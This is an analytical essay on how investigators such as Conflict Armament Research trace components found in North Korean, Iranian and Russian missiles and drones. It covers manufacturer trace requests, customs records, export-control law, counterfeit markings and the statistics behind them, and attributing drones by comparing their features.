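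Tracing the components of a single missile can require letters to many companies. In one early North Korean missile, Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found more than 290 components of 50 different models and linked them to 26 companies in eight jurisdictions, according to its *North Korean missile relies on recent electronic components*. By September 2026, CAR had examined the debris of 11 North Korean missiles, recovered hundreds of components and traced 81 of them, according to Militarnyi's *CAR* (2026). About half of the 81 were confirmed or suspected counterfeits, and a brand owner has no record of selling a part it didn't make.

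The main result of the 1,500 requests is that hundreds of supply chains, for parts from different manufacturers, led to a handful of large distributors. CAR and Hayes conclude that distributors share the responsibility for preventing diversion.

Large distributors would dominate the lists of buyers even if none of them had done anything wrong, for the same reason as the giant distributor in the Tarnbeck example, so the overlap is weak evidence of misconduct. It is much more useful for deciding where to look next, because a company that handled parts from hundreds of chains has customer records that could extend all of them. The overlap also makes enforcement easier, since it takes less work to get five distributors to check their customers than to get 300 manufacturers to do so.

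Most of the middlemen CAR has investigated are local distributors and online retailers trying to make a profit, with no direct links to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities. Exceptions include Sahara Thunder, which the US Treasury sanctioned in April 2024 as a front company run by Iran's defence ministry.

Manufacturers tend to give similar reasons for the gaps in their knowledge. When CAR traced the signal relay from a North Korean missile in January 2025, the European manufacturer cited the missing serial numbers. It also said that the relay fits into many larger civilian systems, that several distribution partners sell it, and that manufacturers and exporters cannot keep track of resales, including online resales.

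Other companies describe the same limits. The German chipmaker Infineon has put a "No Russia" clause in its distribution agreements and prints the ban on every delivery note, according to Kyiv Independent's *How Russian drones exploit European technologies to strike Ukraine, and beyond*. It has said that it is difficult to control sales over a product's whole lifetime. Würth Elektronik, another German company, told DW that Russia might be using stock delivered before the sanctions.

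A date code can test the old-stock explanation. In January 2026 Ukraine shot down a new type of Russian drone, the Geran-5, that contained an oscillator from the American company CTS made in September 2025, according to the Kyiv Independent's *American, European microchips found in Russia's latest missile-like drone* (2026). That part could not have come from pre-war stock. The claim that resales are invisible is harder to test. It suits the companies, but it is probably true of most parts that cost a few cents.

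Hayes adds that the original manufacturer often has information that distributors typically lack and that would expose a suspicious purchase. The distributor knows the customer, but even if both companies are honest, each may know too little to refuse the sale.

### Two parts from one European company

The most detailed supply chain that CAR and Hayes describe ends in a North Korean ballistic missile of the KN-23 or KN-24 type. In 2024 CAR examined the navigation systems of three such missiles used against Ukraine, one in March and two in September. It found that the same company in the EU had made two of the components.

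The company cooperated. It had made one part in November 2017 and the other in March 2021, and in each case the goods left the following month. It had exported them legally, in several consignments, to a distributor in Hong Kong. CAR's diagram of the route also includes a Hong Kong logistics provider.

The trace from the March 2024 missile then led to three companies in China, the reported customers. CAR calls them Wholesalers A, B and C, and labels all three as listed end users in its diagram. A wholesaler buys goods to resell them, so if these companies were acting as wholesalers, the paperwork did not name the actual users of the parts.

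CAR investigated the three companies and learned more about two of them. Wholesaler A had taken part in trade shows between China and North Korea since at least 2009, and Kim Jong-il, then North Korea's leader, had reportedly visited it in the mid-2000s. Wholesaler B was a customer for the components documented in both March and September 2024.

Wholesaler A had the contacts to sell to North Korea, but that does not show that it sold these parts there. Wholesaler B's repeated appearance connects it to the components themselves, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much of the distributor's trade went through B. If B bought half of everything the distributor sold, appearing twice would not be surprising. CAR has not published those quantities.

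The next name in the diagram is the February 11 Factory at the Ryongsong Machine Complex in North Korea, which assembles the missile. No published invoice, customs entry or bank transfer connects any of the wholesalers to the factory. It is presumably in the diagram because analysts know where North Korea builds this missile, rather than because of a sales record. CAR first examined these missiles more than six years after the older part was shipped and almost three years after the newer one was.

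In that time, a wholesaler could have sold the parts directly to a North Korean buyer, or to another Chinese trader who then sold them to one. Somebody in China could also have soldered them onto a circuit board and sold the board. According to experts cited by Egypt Independent, there is no reliable information on exactly how such components enter North Korea, though they probably pass through China.

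The trace still narrows down when a breach could have occurred. North Korea has been under continuous UN sanctions since 2006, and the older part did not exist before November 2017, so it must have entered the country while the sanctions were in force. If the sanctions covered it, somebody broke them after the last recorded sale.

### Working backwards from the importer

Investigators can also work backwards from the importing country's trade records. Customs declarations and shipping documents typically name the sender, the recipient and the goods, and commercial services sell access to many of these records. Conflict Armament Research's *Red flags in trade data* is a separate study of this method. If the manufacturer's records lead as far as a Chinese trader, and Russian import records lead back to the same trader, investigators may be able to connect the two halves of the supply chain.

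KB Navis, a Russian company, makes the SN-99 satellite-navigation unit, which CAR has found in several Russian missiles, including the Kh-59 and Kh-101. KB Navis used to obtain navigation equipment from a European subsidiary. Trade records analysed by CAR show that it stopped buying in Europe immediately after February 2022, while its trade with one Chinese company increased significantly. China and Hong Kong already supplied a significant share of KB Navis's imports before the invasion, and that share grew in 2023 and 2024.

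Part of that growth occurs simply because European deliveries stop, which raises the Chinese share even if China sends nothing extra. The increase in trade with the Chinese company is better evidence that KB Navis found a replacement. Sanctions against KB Navis itself came too late to cause the break with Europe, since the United States imposed them in February 2024 and the EU and Britain in November 2024. The more likely causes are the general restrictions of 2022 and suppliers' decisions to leave Russia.

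JSC Morion, another Russian company, makes oscillators that keep time in electronic circuits. CAR has found them in Iskander-M, Kinzhal and Kh-101 missiles. Before 2022, Morion had won 395 contracts to supply Russia's missile, rocket and aerospace industry. The United States sanctioned it in October 2024 and the EU in February 2025, but according to trade data it kept importing components. Companies in Europe, North America and Asia sent goods to a company in China, which forwarded them to Russia. When CAR and Hayes wrote in 2025, the United States had sanctioned the Chinese company but the EU had not.

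The records for Morion trace shipments across the border to a named military supplier, a link still missing in the North Korean case. But they do not identify individual parts. A customs entry might describe 2,000 integrated circuits by a tariff code, without lot numbers, and CAR notes that shippers in different countries often use different codes for the same item. An investigator can show that Morion was importing foreign components and that its oscillators were in Russian missiles. To show that a particular foreign chip travelled in a particular shipment, the investigator would also need a packing list or a serial number.

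Journalists tried to trace an Austrian sensor from its manufacturer to the Russian drone it ended up in. Ukrainian military intelligence had found the sensor in a Geran-2, the Russian version of the Shahed, and dated it to 2024. The manufacturer, ams-OSRAM, said it had delivered the sensor to a Hong Kong company in July 2024, and that the sensor then went to a Chinese company that ams-OSRAM considered the end user. The contract prohibited military use. The manufacturer did not know what happened to the sensor after that.

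The Kyiv Independent and its partners searched leaked Russian customs records and found no deliveries of ams-OSRAM products after early 2024. They concluded that the sensor had more likely entered Russia inside a Chinese-made device, such as the servo drives in which Ukrainian intelligence had found it. Missing entries are weak evidence, because a leak can be incomplete and a smuggler can misdescribe goods. But a Bosch spark plug from the same drone supports their conclusion. Bosch had made and sold the plug in China, and it was part of a Chinese-made engine.

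If that explanation is right, the Chinese company may have been the sensor's end user, as the paperwork said. It would have built the sensor into a servo drive and sold the drive. Investigators would then have to trace the servo drive, which has its own manufacturer, marks and possibly serial number, and ams-OSRAM's records would not help them do that.

Customs records can also lead to another reseller. The Kyiv Independent found that Niokr-Trade, a Moscow trading company, had bought Texas Instruments-branded chips through a distributor in Shenzhen. Niokr-Trade advertises an "unlimited assortment" of imported components to Russian customers. Many similar Russian traders sell to both civilian producers and arms manufacturers. An importer's name therefore doesn't identify the military customer, so the investigator also needs sales records from the Russian importer.

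### Parts that needed no licence

Manufacturers and governments have often told CAR that the components were not subject to export controls when the company sold them. If so, the sale may show where the components went without being an offence.

Under EU law, a prosecutor would need more than the invoice. For goods that are not on the control list, the catch-all clause in Article 4.1 of Regulation 2021/821 applies only if the exporter has information about their intended use, and it covers only three uses: in chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for a military purpose in a country under an arms embargo, or as parts for military items exported from an EU country without permission. The regulation dates from May 2021, after both shipments in the North Korean case, so a prosecutor would have to rely on the earlier rules.

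The EU has an arms embargo on China, but it began under the European Economic Community, the EU's predecessor, and Hayes writes that EU law's definition of an arms embargo excludes it. Selling an unlisted chip for military use in China would therefore not trigger the clause's embargo provision. CAR has criticised Article 4.1 for emphasising where the end user is, which makes it a poor fit for cases in which a buyer in a permitted country changes the stated use.

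American law is broader in one respect. Section 744.3 of the Export Administration Regulations can require a licence for any item subject to those regulations, including low-technology EAR99 goods, if it is for certain missiles or drones. The rule covers 22 countries.

Companies can also fail to pass on information about a part's legal status. Britain restricts many aircraft and drone parts under PL9009, a heading that applies only to exports to Iran. A British company that doesn't trade with Iran may record such parts as uncontrolled to save work, which is legal. Its customer never learns about the restriction and can plausibly claim ignorance after reselling the part to somebody who ships it to Iran. PL9009 doesn't cover ordinary electronic components.

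The G7 and the EU use a Common High Priority List to draw attention to the parts that keep turning up in wreckage. They updated it in February 2024, and it now covers 50 tariff lines. In a preliminary comparison, CAR found that less than 10 per cent of the components in its sample were outside the list. The list is meant to make sellers check their customers more carefully, but it does not create a licence requirement, and many of the listed items also come from countries that don't apply it.

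An investigator who traces an unlisted converter to an apparently legal sale in 2021 has found only the start of its route. Proving that the sale was unlawful would require evidence of what the exporter knew at the time, such as an email about the real customer or an official warning. The later resale may have broken a contract or another country's law, or it may have broken no law that applies where the trader is. Only about 60 countries support the sanctions on Russia, according to Infineon.

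A trace request can change the exporter's legal position. Conflict Armament Research describes its requests as formal notice of suspected illicit activity. A manufacturer might learn from a request in 2024 that a part it sold in 2021 reached a North Korean missile through a particular Hong Kong distributor. It did not know this at the time of the sale, and the request cannot make that sale unlawful. But if it sends the same distributor more parts the next month without asking questions, it will find it much harder to argue that it had no reason for suspicion.

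## Checking whether the markings are genuine

If a part is counterfeit, the brand owner's sales records may contain nothing about it or may list the wrong buyers. Suppose a forger bought one Tarnbeck converter and printed its lot number, LOT 7K331, on 10,000 imitations. Tracing an imitation would lead to Tarnbeck's forty customers, all of whom could be innocent. An investigator therefore needs to know whether the mark is genuine before relying on the trace.

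### How a manufacturer tests a mark

The manufacturer compares the investigator's photographs with its own products. According to Militarnyi, typical signs of a fake are mistakes in the logo, the wrong typeface and date codes from before the company existed. A date code can also be impossible, such as 2360, which would mean the sixtieth week of 2023.

Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found power transistors with an American brand in a North Korean Hwasong-11 missile that hit Ukraine's Poltava region in December 2024. The American company said they were counterfeit. The shape of the casing was wrong, the marks were in the wrong place and the serial numbers did not fit. (These were probably batch codes, since few transistors have individual numbers.)

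The company can also check whether it ever issued the number. If its records are complete and the number isn't in them, the mark is very probably false. But records get lost in mergers, and a contract factory can secretly make and sell extra parts, which would look genuine because they came off the same production line. Finding the number in the records proves less, because a forger can copy a real one. Two objects with the same serial number do indicate a problem, but a lot number is meant to be shared by many parts.

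Some imitations are easy to spot. *A DPRK missile in Ukraine* (Sue, Brewer and Oliemans, 2026) describes an inspection in Kyiv in April 2024, when three UN experts examined the North Korean missile that had hit Kharkiv that January. It contained capacitors with the name "Rnboycan". The Japanese capacitor maker Rubycon has warned on its website that it does not make products with that name.

The same wreckage contained a fist-sized bearing engraved with "JAPAN" and the name of a Japanese company. An Asahi Shimbun journalist photographed it. A company representative compared the photographs with a genuine bearing and said the part was counterfeit because the engraving style was different, but did not elaborate, according to Radio Free Asia's *Japanese firm says its part found on North Korean missile is fake* (2024). This is weak evidence, because a company whose name appears in a North Korean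 missile has an obvious motive to disown the part. The UN experts got a more useful answer when they asked a manufacturer about bearings from the missile, probably the same ones. The manufacturer said an unrelated company in another jurisdiction had made them. An investigator could write to that company to continue the trace.

Complete weapons can be counterfeit too. The Turkish gunmaker Girsan confirmed to Conflict Armament Research (CAR) that one of two pistols with its mark was an unlicensed copy. According to CAR, about 2 per cent of the weapons it had traced were counterfeit, though the share was much higher in West Africa and Afghanistan.

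### Counterfeit, re-marked and erased

A counterfeit part is one that somebody other than the brand's owner made and sold under that brand. A re-marked part came from a real manufacturer, but somebody later changed the printing, perhaps to sell a used chip from 2012 as new stock from 2023 or a slow chip as a faster model. An erased part is one whose marks somebody has sanded or scraped off. In the electronics trade, "counterfeit" often also covers re-marked parts, so a manufacturer that calls a chip counterfeit may still have made the silicon inside it.

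Counterfeit markings can still help an investigator. The model number shows which part the weapon's builders wanted, or at least thought they were getting. If the same misspelt name or crooked logo turns up in two missiles, the parts may have come from the same forger, though many traders could have sold them. A forger can't copy a label before it exists, so a date code copied from a genuine part made in January 2023 shows that the imitation was marked in that month or later. If the forger invented the code, it isn't evidence of the part's age.

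A re-marked chip has false printing on the outside, but the silicon inside often carries the real maker's logo and a design year. A laboratory can dissolve the plastic and read them under a microscope. This may identify the manufacturer and the earliest date the chip could have been made, but rarely the first buyer, because the original lot number was on the outside. The test also destroys the chip, so a visiting team would need the holder's permission.

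The same method works on a chip with erased marks, and an engineer can often tell what the chip does from the circuit around it. Smugglers remove marks to frustrate tracing, but ordinary electronics companies also remove them to stop competitors from copying a circuit board, so erasure alone does not prove smuggling. Acid can sometimes bring back an erased number on a gun because stamping deforms the metal underneath, but printing on a plastic chip leaves no such trace. A genuine mark can also be on the wrong object, as when somebody moves a label from one server to another.

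False dates are a serious problem for the dating rule, because it relies on the newest part in the weapon. If a trader printed "2023" on a chip from 2012 and the investigator believed it, a drone built before an embargo could appear to have been built after it. Russian drones now contain parts with very recent dates. *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (Yurchenko, 2026) reports that Ukraine shot down a jet-powered Geran-4 drone over Kyiv Oblast in mid-August 2026, and that a Ukrainian intelligence report concluded that US and European manufacturers had made some of its components only months earlier. Forgers have a strong reason to print recent dates, so it matters whether the manufacturers have confirmed the dates on these parts.

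### Counterfeits in eleven North Korean missiles

CAR's most detailed figures on counterfeits come from its September 2026 study of 11 North Korean missiles. CAR sent 147 requests to manufacturers, and 42 of the 81 components it traced (51.9 per cent) were confirmed or suspected counterfeits. The share was 16 per cent for components from Iranian weapons and about 20 per cent for those from Russian weapons.

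Militarnyi also reproduces a diagram from the study in which 38 of 50 responses from manufacturers (76 per cent) indicated confirmed or suspected counterfeits. This is a share of letters, whereas 51.9 per cent is a share of parts, and one letter can cover several parts. If the 50 responses covered all 81 components, the 38 letters about counterfeits covered 42 components and the other 12 letters covered 39. This is plausible but still a guess, because neither Militarnyi nor the other news reports explain how CAR counted. Ten companies confirmed that marks on their products were definitely or probably false. If all 38 letters came from those ten, each company sent about four on average.

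In *Более половины деталей в ракетах КНДР оказались подделкой*, published in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, Бережная (2026) wrote that 51.9 per cent of the parts in the missiles were fake. As the article later makes clear, the figure covers only the 81 components that were traced. CAR had recovered hundreds of components. If the total was 500, the 42 known counterfeits would be 8.4 per cent of it, and nobody would know how many of the 419 untraced parts were genuine.

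The 81 are unlikely to be a fair sample of the rest. CAR can write to a manufacturer only if it can read a brand on the part, and an investigator who notices a crooked logo may be keener to ask about it. Companies may also be more willing to answer when the part is fake, because denying they made it helps them and reveals nothing about their customers, while an honest answer about a genuine part means naming a buyer. Both effects would raise the share of parts found to be fake, but a good forgery with a copied lot number may pass as genuine in a photograph, which would lower it.

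The unanswered requests make the share of counterfeits very uncertain. If the 50 responses were answers to the 147 requests, 97 requests got no answer. The share of requests that were about counterfeits could then be anywhere from 26 per cent, if all the unanswered ones were about genuine parts, to 92 per cent, if none were.

The gap between North Korea and the other two countries is more convincing than the percentage itself, provided CAR chose parts the same way for all three. At the Iranian rate, about 13 of the 81 components would be counterfeit instead of 42. That difference is too large to be chance if the parts were independent. They may not be, since one bad reel of transistors could supply several missiles, or several places on one circuit board. The number of separate bad purchases behind the 42 parts would be a better basis for comparison, but the news reports do not give it.

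### What a count of American components counts

A brand name does not show who made a chip, so most published counts of "American components" are counts of American markings. In 2022, summaries by Conflict Armament Research (CAR) described components in Russian weapons as "produced by" companies based in Europe and the United States. By early 2024, CAR was describing 75 per cent of the components in the first Kharkiv missile as "linked to" US companies. Hayes and CAR worded this carefully in 2025, writing that 48 per cent of the components from Iranian drones and North Korean missiles "bear the marks" of US-owned companies.

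News reports are often less careful. The Wall Street Journal's *Inside the Ukrainian Lab Exposing U.S. Chips in Russia's Weapons* (2024) used data from RUSI, a British defence think tank, on 27 Russian weapons and other pieces of military equipment from the first four months of the war. A summary of the report describes 70 per cent of the foreign parts in them as "made by American companies". Militarnyi's *28 out of 37 Parts Made in USA* (2026) made a similar claim in its headline about Russia's Kometa satellite-navigation units. Ukrainian military intelligence supplied the list of parts, presumably compiled from the markings on the chips. "Made in USA" could be wrong even if all 28 are genuine, because many American companies have their chips made abroad.

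Investigators can correct such a count by reporting how many parts have American markings and, separately, how many of those the brand owners have confirmed as theirs. Multiplying the count by an average counterfeit rate would not correct it. Narrative Radar's *Observable data points shared across all narratives*, a digest of claims in the news, reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner said 25 per cent of the American-made components in Russian weapons are counterfeit. (This must mean components with American brands, since a counterfeit is not American-made.) At that rate, 7 of the 28 Kometa parts would be fakes, but all 28 might be genuine, or half of them fake.

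Counterfeits matter for large collections too. War & Sanctions' *Foreign components in weapons*, a database run by Ukrainian military intelligence, listed 6,377 components from 214 weapons in November 2026 and calls them "foreign-produced". That description can be correct even if many of the parts are counterfeit, because a fake American chip made in a third country is still foreign to Russia. Claims about which country the parts came from are much more likely to be wrong. Some publishers warn their readers about counterfeits. *Enabling War Crimes?* (2023), by the human rights group IPHR and the Ukrainian anti-corruption organisation NAKO, has "Western-Made Components" in its subtitle, but its disclaimer mentions counterfeits and says that the report alleges no legal wrongdoing by the manufacturers.

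A count of markings still gives information about the weapon's design. If 28 of 37 parts in a navigation unit have American brands, its builders evidently chose American models, or something sold as equivalent. The count does not show whether American companies supplied the parts. Confirming that a part is counterfeit mainly clears the brand owner of suspicion. It does not rule out an embargo breach, since a ban on supplying missile parts may apply whatever name is printed on them.

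### Do the counterfeits show that sanctions work?

Militarnyi's article concludes that widespread use of counterfeits indicates that sanctions are working, because they force North Korea, Iran and Russia to buy on the black market. Бережная attributes much the same explanation to CAR. Sokolin's *North Korea turning to knock-off parts for missiles used in Ukraine* (2026) reads the findings as a sign that sanctions are limiting North Korea's access to original components. After Ukrainian officials met CAR in October 2025, the President's Office had already said that states under sanctions were losing access to verified supply chains and that counterfeits were becoming more common, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia, Iran, DPRK lose access to military component supplies, start counterfeiting parts* (2025).

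Sanctions could plausibly lead North Korean buyers to more fakes. An authorised distributor that checks its customers will refuse a North Korean buyer, who then has to use traders with no connection to the manufacturer, and those traders sell more fakes. But a buyer who just wanted cheap parts quickly would use the same traders even without sanctions. Martyn Williams of 38 North, a research project on North Korea, said in The Star's *Debris from North Korean missile in Ukraine could expose procurement networks* (2024) that many American companies' components were easy to get online or in electronics markets around the world. He added that missiles also contain much more specialised parts that are harder to buy.

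Fakes are common in those markets anyway. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported on them in *Suspect Counterfeit Electronic Parts Can Be Found on Internet Purchasing Platforms* (2012), part of its work on the Pentagon's supply chain. ERAI, a company that collects reports of suspect parts from the electronics trade, found that 29.4 per cent of the parts reported to it in 2024 carried brands that were new to its records, according to *ERAI's Annual Counterfeit Parts Report* in Supply Chain Connect. Most of these were suspected counterfeits, which suggests that forgers have moved beyond the famous names. Katsuhisa Furukawa, a former member of the UN panel on North Korea, told the Asahi Shimbun that middlemen had quite possibly tricked the North Koreans. Middlemen could trick buyers in this way with or without sanctions.

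The differences between the three countries don't show whether sanctions explain the counterfeits. North Korea has been under UN sanctions since 2006 and has the highest share of counterfeits, which fits that explanation. But Iran has also faced various restrictions for about twenty years, and its share is slightly below that of Russia, which came under most of its sanctions only in 2022. North Korea may just be a poorer or less careful buyer. A better test would compare the counterfeit share in North Korea's missiles with the share among the same component models that civilian factories buy from the same markets. If the shares were equal, the market would explain the counterfeits, though sanctions might still be why North Korea was buying there.

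Whether sanctions are working also depends on what "working" means. Sanctions can make parts worse or more expensive without stopping production, and North Korea was still building these missiles in 2024. Hayes and CAR concluded in 2025 that sanctions had mainly shifted Russia's procurement to other markets. If the dates on the parts in the Geran-4 are genuine, Russia can still get new Western components within months.

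The claim that counterfeit parts make the missiles miss is even weaker. Militarnyi writes that uncertified parts help explain why so many North Korean missiles went off course in early 2024, while Бережная reports that CAR said only that they may be one factor. Furukawa also thinks that poor bearings could reduce accuracy. But an unlicensed copy can work properly, and so can a used chip with a new date on it. To show that counterfeits caused the misses, investigators would have to find more of them in missiles that missed than in missiles that hit, or show in laboratory tests that the suspect parts fail.

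## Identifying the maker by comparing weapons from different places

Many military drones have no maker's name on them, so investigators don't know where to send a trace request. They can still identify the maker by comparing the drone with others whose origin they know. They look at the construction of the frame, the routing and labelling of the cables, the part numbers, and the format of the serial numbers. The outward shape is weaker evidence than any of these, because a copyist can imitate it from a good photograph but would have to take a drone apart to imitate the inside of a wing.

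### Seven drones from Yemen

On 26 February 2017 the Houthis displayed four drones that they said they had designed and built themselves. One was the Qasef-1, which they had been crashing into the radars of the Saudi-led coalition's Patriot air-defence batteries. Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017) describes seven Qasef-1s that CAR examined in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Emirati forces had stopped a truck carrying six, partly assembled, in Yemen's Marib governorate and recovered the seventh after it reportedly crash-landed near Aden airport.

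The drones were nearly identical in design to the Ababil, which is made by the Iranian company HESA. Three drones from the truck had the serial numbers 22-122-33, 22-122-34 and 22-122-38, and the one from Aden had 22-122-39. Numbers this close suggest a single production line. The prefix "22-" also appears on Iranian-made Ababils, which connects that line to Iran.

A prefix is easy to paint on, but the Houthis had no reason to add an Iranian one to a drone they were presenting as their own. The UAE had a motive to make the drones look Iranian because it was fighting the Houthis, and it helped pay for a later study by Conflict Armament Research (CAR), *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen*. But a forger would have had to put corresponding numbers on the bodies and internal parts of several aircraft, and nothing in CAR's findings suggests that anyone did.

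The drones also contained gyroscopes labelled "V10", with no maker's name and serial numbers from 1233 to 2218. Islamic State had displayed another V10, number 2301, from an Iranian-made Ababil-3 drone in Iraq. In Popular Science's *Iran built a guided missile in a drone's body for rebels*, Tim Michetti of CAR explained that the assumption is that all these gyroscopes came from one purchase order, presumably Iran's.

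The nearest two numbers, 2218 and 2301, are 83 apart. Whether that is close depends on how many V10s exist. If the numbers run from 1 to 9999, a randomly chosen gyroscope has about a 6 per cent chance of having a number within 83 of one of the seven from Yemen. If the factory made only 2,500, the chance is 26 per cent. Several customers could also have bought from the same production run. The Iraqi number came from a picture on Twitter, a kind of source that CAR normally uses only as background.

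Ajel's *Drones used in Saudi Aramco attack have Iranian components* reports that UN experts later saw a similar gyroscope from an Iranian drone that the US military had obtained in Afghanistan, and another in a shipment of cruise missiles seized on its way to Yemen. These finds make the gyroscope a better sign of Iranian supply than the gap of 83 is.

### How much each match adds

An invented example shows how such matches combine. Investigators find an unmarked drone and think it equally likely that the Corvane factory built it or that somebody else did, so the odds are 1 to 1. The drone's cables are tied in an unusual way, which is ten times as common in Corvane's drones as in other people's. This number is the likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing the feature if Corvane built the drone, divided by the probability of seeing it if somebody else did. The serial number also has a format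 that is five times as common in Corvane's drones. If the two features are independent, the investigators multiply:

1 × 10 × 5 = 50.

The odds are now 50 to 1 that Corvane built the drone, a probability of 50/51, or 98 per cent.

But suppose the number is printed on a ready-made bundle of cables, so that every drone with the unusual ties also has that number format, whoever built it. The number format then adds no information once the investigators have seen the ties. The odds stay at 10 to 1, a probability of 91 per cent, and the probability of accusing the wrong factory is more than four times as high as the investigators thought.

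Parts that anyone can buy have likelihood ratios close to 1. The Qasef-1 found near Aden had a Chinese-branded DLE-111 petrol engine. The manufacturer told Conflict Armament Research (CAR) that shops on Taobao, Alibaba and eBay sold its engines and that it kept no records of serial numbers. It thought the engine CAR had asked about, which came from another drone attack in Yemen, might be counterfeit. More recently, UNITED24 Media reported that Ukrainian military intelligence had identified a DLE-111 in an Iranian Shahed-107 drone and said that Ukraine had repeatedly found engines of this class in Russian-operated drones. If 60 per cent of Corvane's drones and 50 per cent of everybody else's had such an engine, finding one would only raise the odds from 50:1 to 60:1.

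Ten different common parts, each with a ratio of 1.2, would multiply the odds by about six if the matches were independent. They may not be, because a builder who copies another drone's parts list gets all ten matches at once.

### The drones that Russia used in Ukraine

CAR used the same method in Ukraine from 2 to 5 November 2022, examining the wreckage of three types of drone, the Shahed-131, the Shahed-136 and the larger Mohajer-6. FlightGlobal reports that the team compared the drones' cabling, labels, airframe structure, servo motors (which move the control surfaces), mechanical gyroscopes, and part and serial numbers with those of Iranian drones that CAR had documented in the Middle East between 2017 and 2022. CAR concluded that the similarities "strongly suggest" a common manufacturing origin in Iran.

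The six features are probably worth fewer than six independent pieces of evidence, since one assembly line, for example, would determine both the cabling and the labels. The match was also incomplete, because the older drones had off-the-shelf autopilots and crude circuit boards, while the Shaheds in Ukraine had much better electronics. One would expect this difference if a manufacturer had improved its product, but it means the identification depends mainly on the other features.

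The comparison also depends on the drones from the Middle East being Iranian, but investigators had recovered many of them from armed groups that Iran denied supplying. On 28 September 2022, Iran attacked Kurdish groups in northern Iraq with missiles and drones and publicly claimed the attack, so the wreckage was a better reference. The US Defense Intelligence Agency's *Iranian UAVs in Ukraine* (2023) compares it with Shahed-131s recovered in Ukraine the same autumn. The engines were nearly identical, and the wing stabilisers had the same honeycomb-like material inside.

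The agency works for a government that was arming Ukraine, but it published its photographs and put debris on display, so others could check the resemblance. Iran's claim proves only that Iran used the drones in Iraq, but given its drone industry, Iran also seems the most likely builder. On 5 November, the last day of CAR's visit to Ukraine, Iran's foreign minister admitted supplying Russia with "a limited number of drones", but said Iran had delivered them before the war.

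### A name on the spark plugs

Investigators usually need more than resemblance to identify the company that made a part. They had long suspected that the Iranian company Mado built the Shahed-136's engine, and Britain, the United States and the EU sanctioned Mado in December 2022. But the engines had no unique marks, so the investigators were "confident, but not certain", according to CAR, quoted in The National's *Iranian engine maker conclusively linked to drones hitting Ukraine* (2023).

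In January 2023 Conflict Armament Research (CAR) found Mado's brand on the spark plug caps of two engines in Kyiv. Labels on the cables read "550", probably for Mado's MD-550 engine. CAR's *New Evidence Confirms Identity of Iranian Drone Engine Maker* (2023) calls the evidence conclusive. The cable labels make it unlikely that the branded caps were spare parts on another company's engines. The design also matches. The Defense Intelligence Agency compared an engine from Ukraine with pictures of Mado's engine, which was shown at an Iranian aerospace exhibition in October 2014.

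The serial numbers are weaker evidence. The engines and their parts typically had eight-digit numbers starting with 100. Conflict Armament Research noted that UN investigators had seen the same pattern on jet engines from cruise missiles that the Houthis fired at the UAE in January 2022. Mado's known products are piston and rotary engines, according to Iran Watch's *The Private Companies Propelling Iran’s Drone Industry*. Either Mado also makes jet engines or several Iranian manufacturers use the same numbering system. If several manufacturers use it, the pattern would be evidence that the engines came from Iran's arms industry, but not that Mado made them.

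Mado had copied the engine from a German one. CNN (2023) reports that Iran illicitly acquired drone engines from the German company Limbach in 2006, and Mado's founder announced his own engine three years later. Somebody had also erased the original serial numbers on foreign-made parts such as carburettors, and sometimes added new ones. This prevented CAR from tracing the parts' suppliers, but Mado's name was still on the spark plug caps.

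UNITED24 Media's *Russian Shahed engines fail mid-flight unlike Iranian originals* describes later Russian and Chinese versions of the MD-550, which is itself a copy. The Russian engines typically last four to five hours and some of the Chinese ones two at most, while the Iranian ones can run for more than 20. The design alone therefore no longer identifies an unmarked engine as Mado's, but such large differences in lifespan suggest differences in metal or machining that a laboratory might detect.

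### One Japanese batch in two wars

Sales records can link two weapons regardless of their design. In 2023 CAR found a Japanese-made component in the wreckage of a Shahed-136 in Ukraine. The manufacturer confirmed that the UN panel on Yemen had seen the same model in triangular "Delta-design" drones used against Saudi Arabia in 2019. With the manufacturer's help, CAR established that the components came from the same production batch, which had gone to a Hong Kong company in 2017, as CAR and Hayes report. The paperwork listed an electronics firm in China as the end user. The Hong Kong company came under multilateral sanctions only later.

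*Rapport final du Groupe d'experts sur le Yémen* (Gunaratne, Himmiche and colleagues, 2020) described the delta-wing drone as a new type in the Yemen war. The type first appeared in Iran, at a private display in May 2014, according to the Washington Institute's *UN Exposes Houthi Reliance on Iranian Weapons*. The UN panel withdrew that version of its report, S/2020/70, in April 2020 after learning that one of its letters had never reached the state it was addressed to. The corrected report is S/2020/326.

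Somebody who copied the airframe would not automatically get components from the same 2017 delivery, so the shared batch adds evidence beyond the drones' resemblance, like the second feature in the 50-to-1 case. As with any lot number, how much it adds depends on how many customers the Hong Kong company sold the batch to. CAR has not published any record of how the parts got from Hong Kong to a drone factory.

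### Copies and kits

The main objection to the method is that copies, and drones assembled elsewhere from the original maker's parts, share the original's features. A likelihood ratio depends on the alternative explanation. A honeycomb wing may be a hundred times as likely in an Iranian drone as in one designed independently. But if the alternative is a Russian factory assembling Iranian kits, the wing is equally likely in both cases, so finding it doesn't change the odds.

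Russia had such a factory, at Alabuga in Tatarstan. It initially received components directly from Iran, so its first drones were virtually identical to an Iranian version except for a letter "Ы" painted on the wingtips, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Alabuga’s Shahed 136 Warheads* (2024) puts the deliveries at about 600 disassembled drones and enough components for almost 1,350 more. Comparison can correctly identify the parts of these drones as Iranian but give the wrong country of assembly.

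Investigators therefore look for differences as well as similarities. In July 2018 CAR examined another Qasef-1 from Yemen. Its engine and most of its internal parts matched those of the earlier seven, but its frame included crudely moulded fibreglass, and its body parts had handwritten numbers instead of the factory's serial plates. CAR suspected that the Houthis had built the frame themselves, perhaps because a frame is harder to smuggle than electronics. Gunaratne and colleagues also found that middlemen were sending commercial engines, servo motors and electronics to Houthi areas, where drones were assembled. The crude frame makes it less likely that the workshops that built it had also built the first seven drones, though they could have lost skilled workers or materials since then.

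Where a weapon was seized can also help identify its maker. Emirati forces seized six of the first seven drones on a truck that had reportedly come through Oman, a known smuggling route. If that is true, Houthi workshops are very unlikely to have made them, but the claim about the route comes from confidential government sources. A Sammad, a longer-range Houthi drone, provided firmer evidence. Conflict Armament Research reports that somebody had ground the serial number off its German engine, but the UN panel recovered it and traced the engine through a Greek company to a company in Iran.

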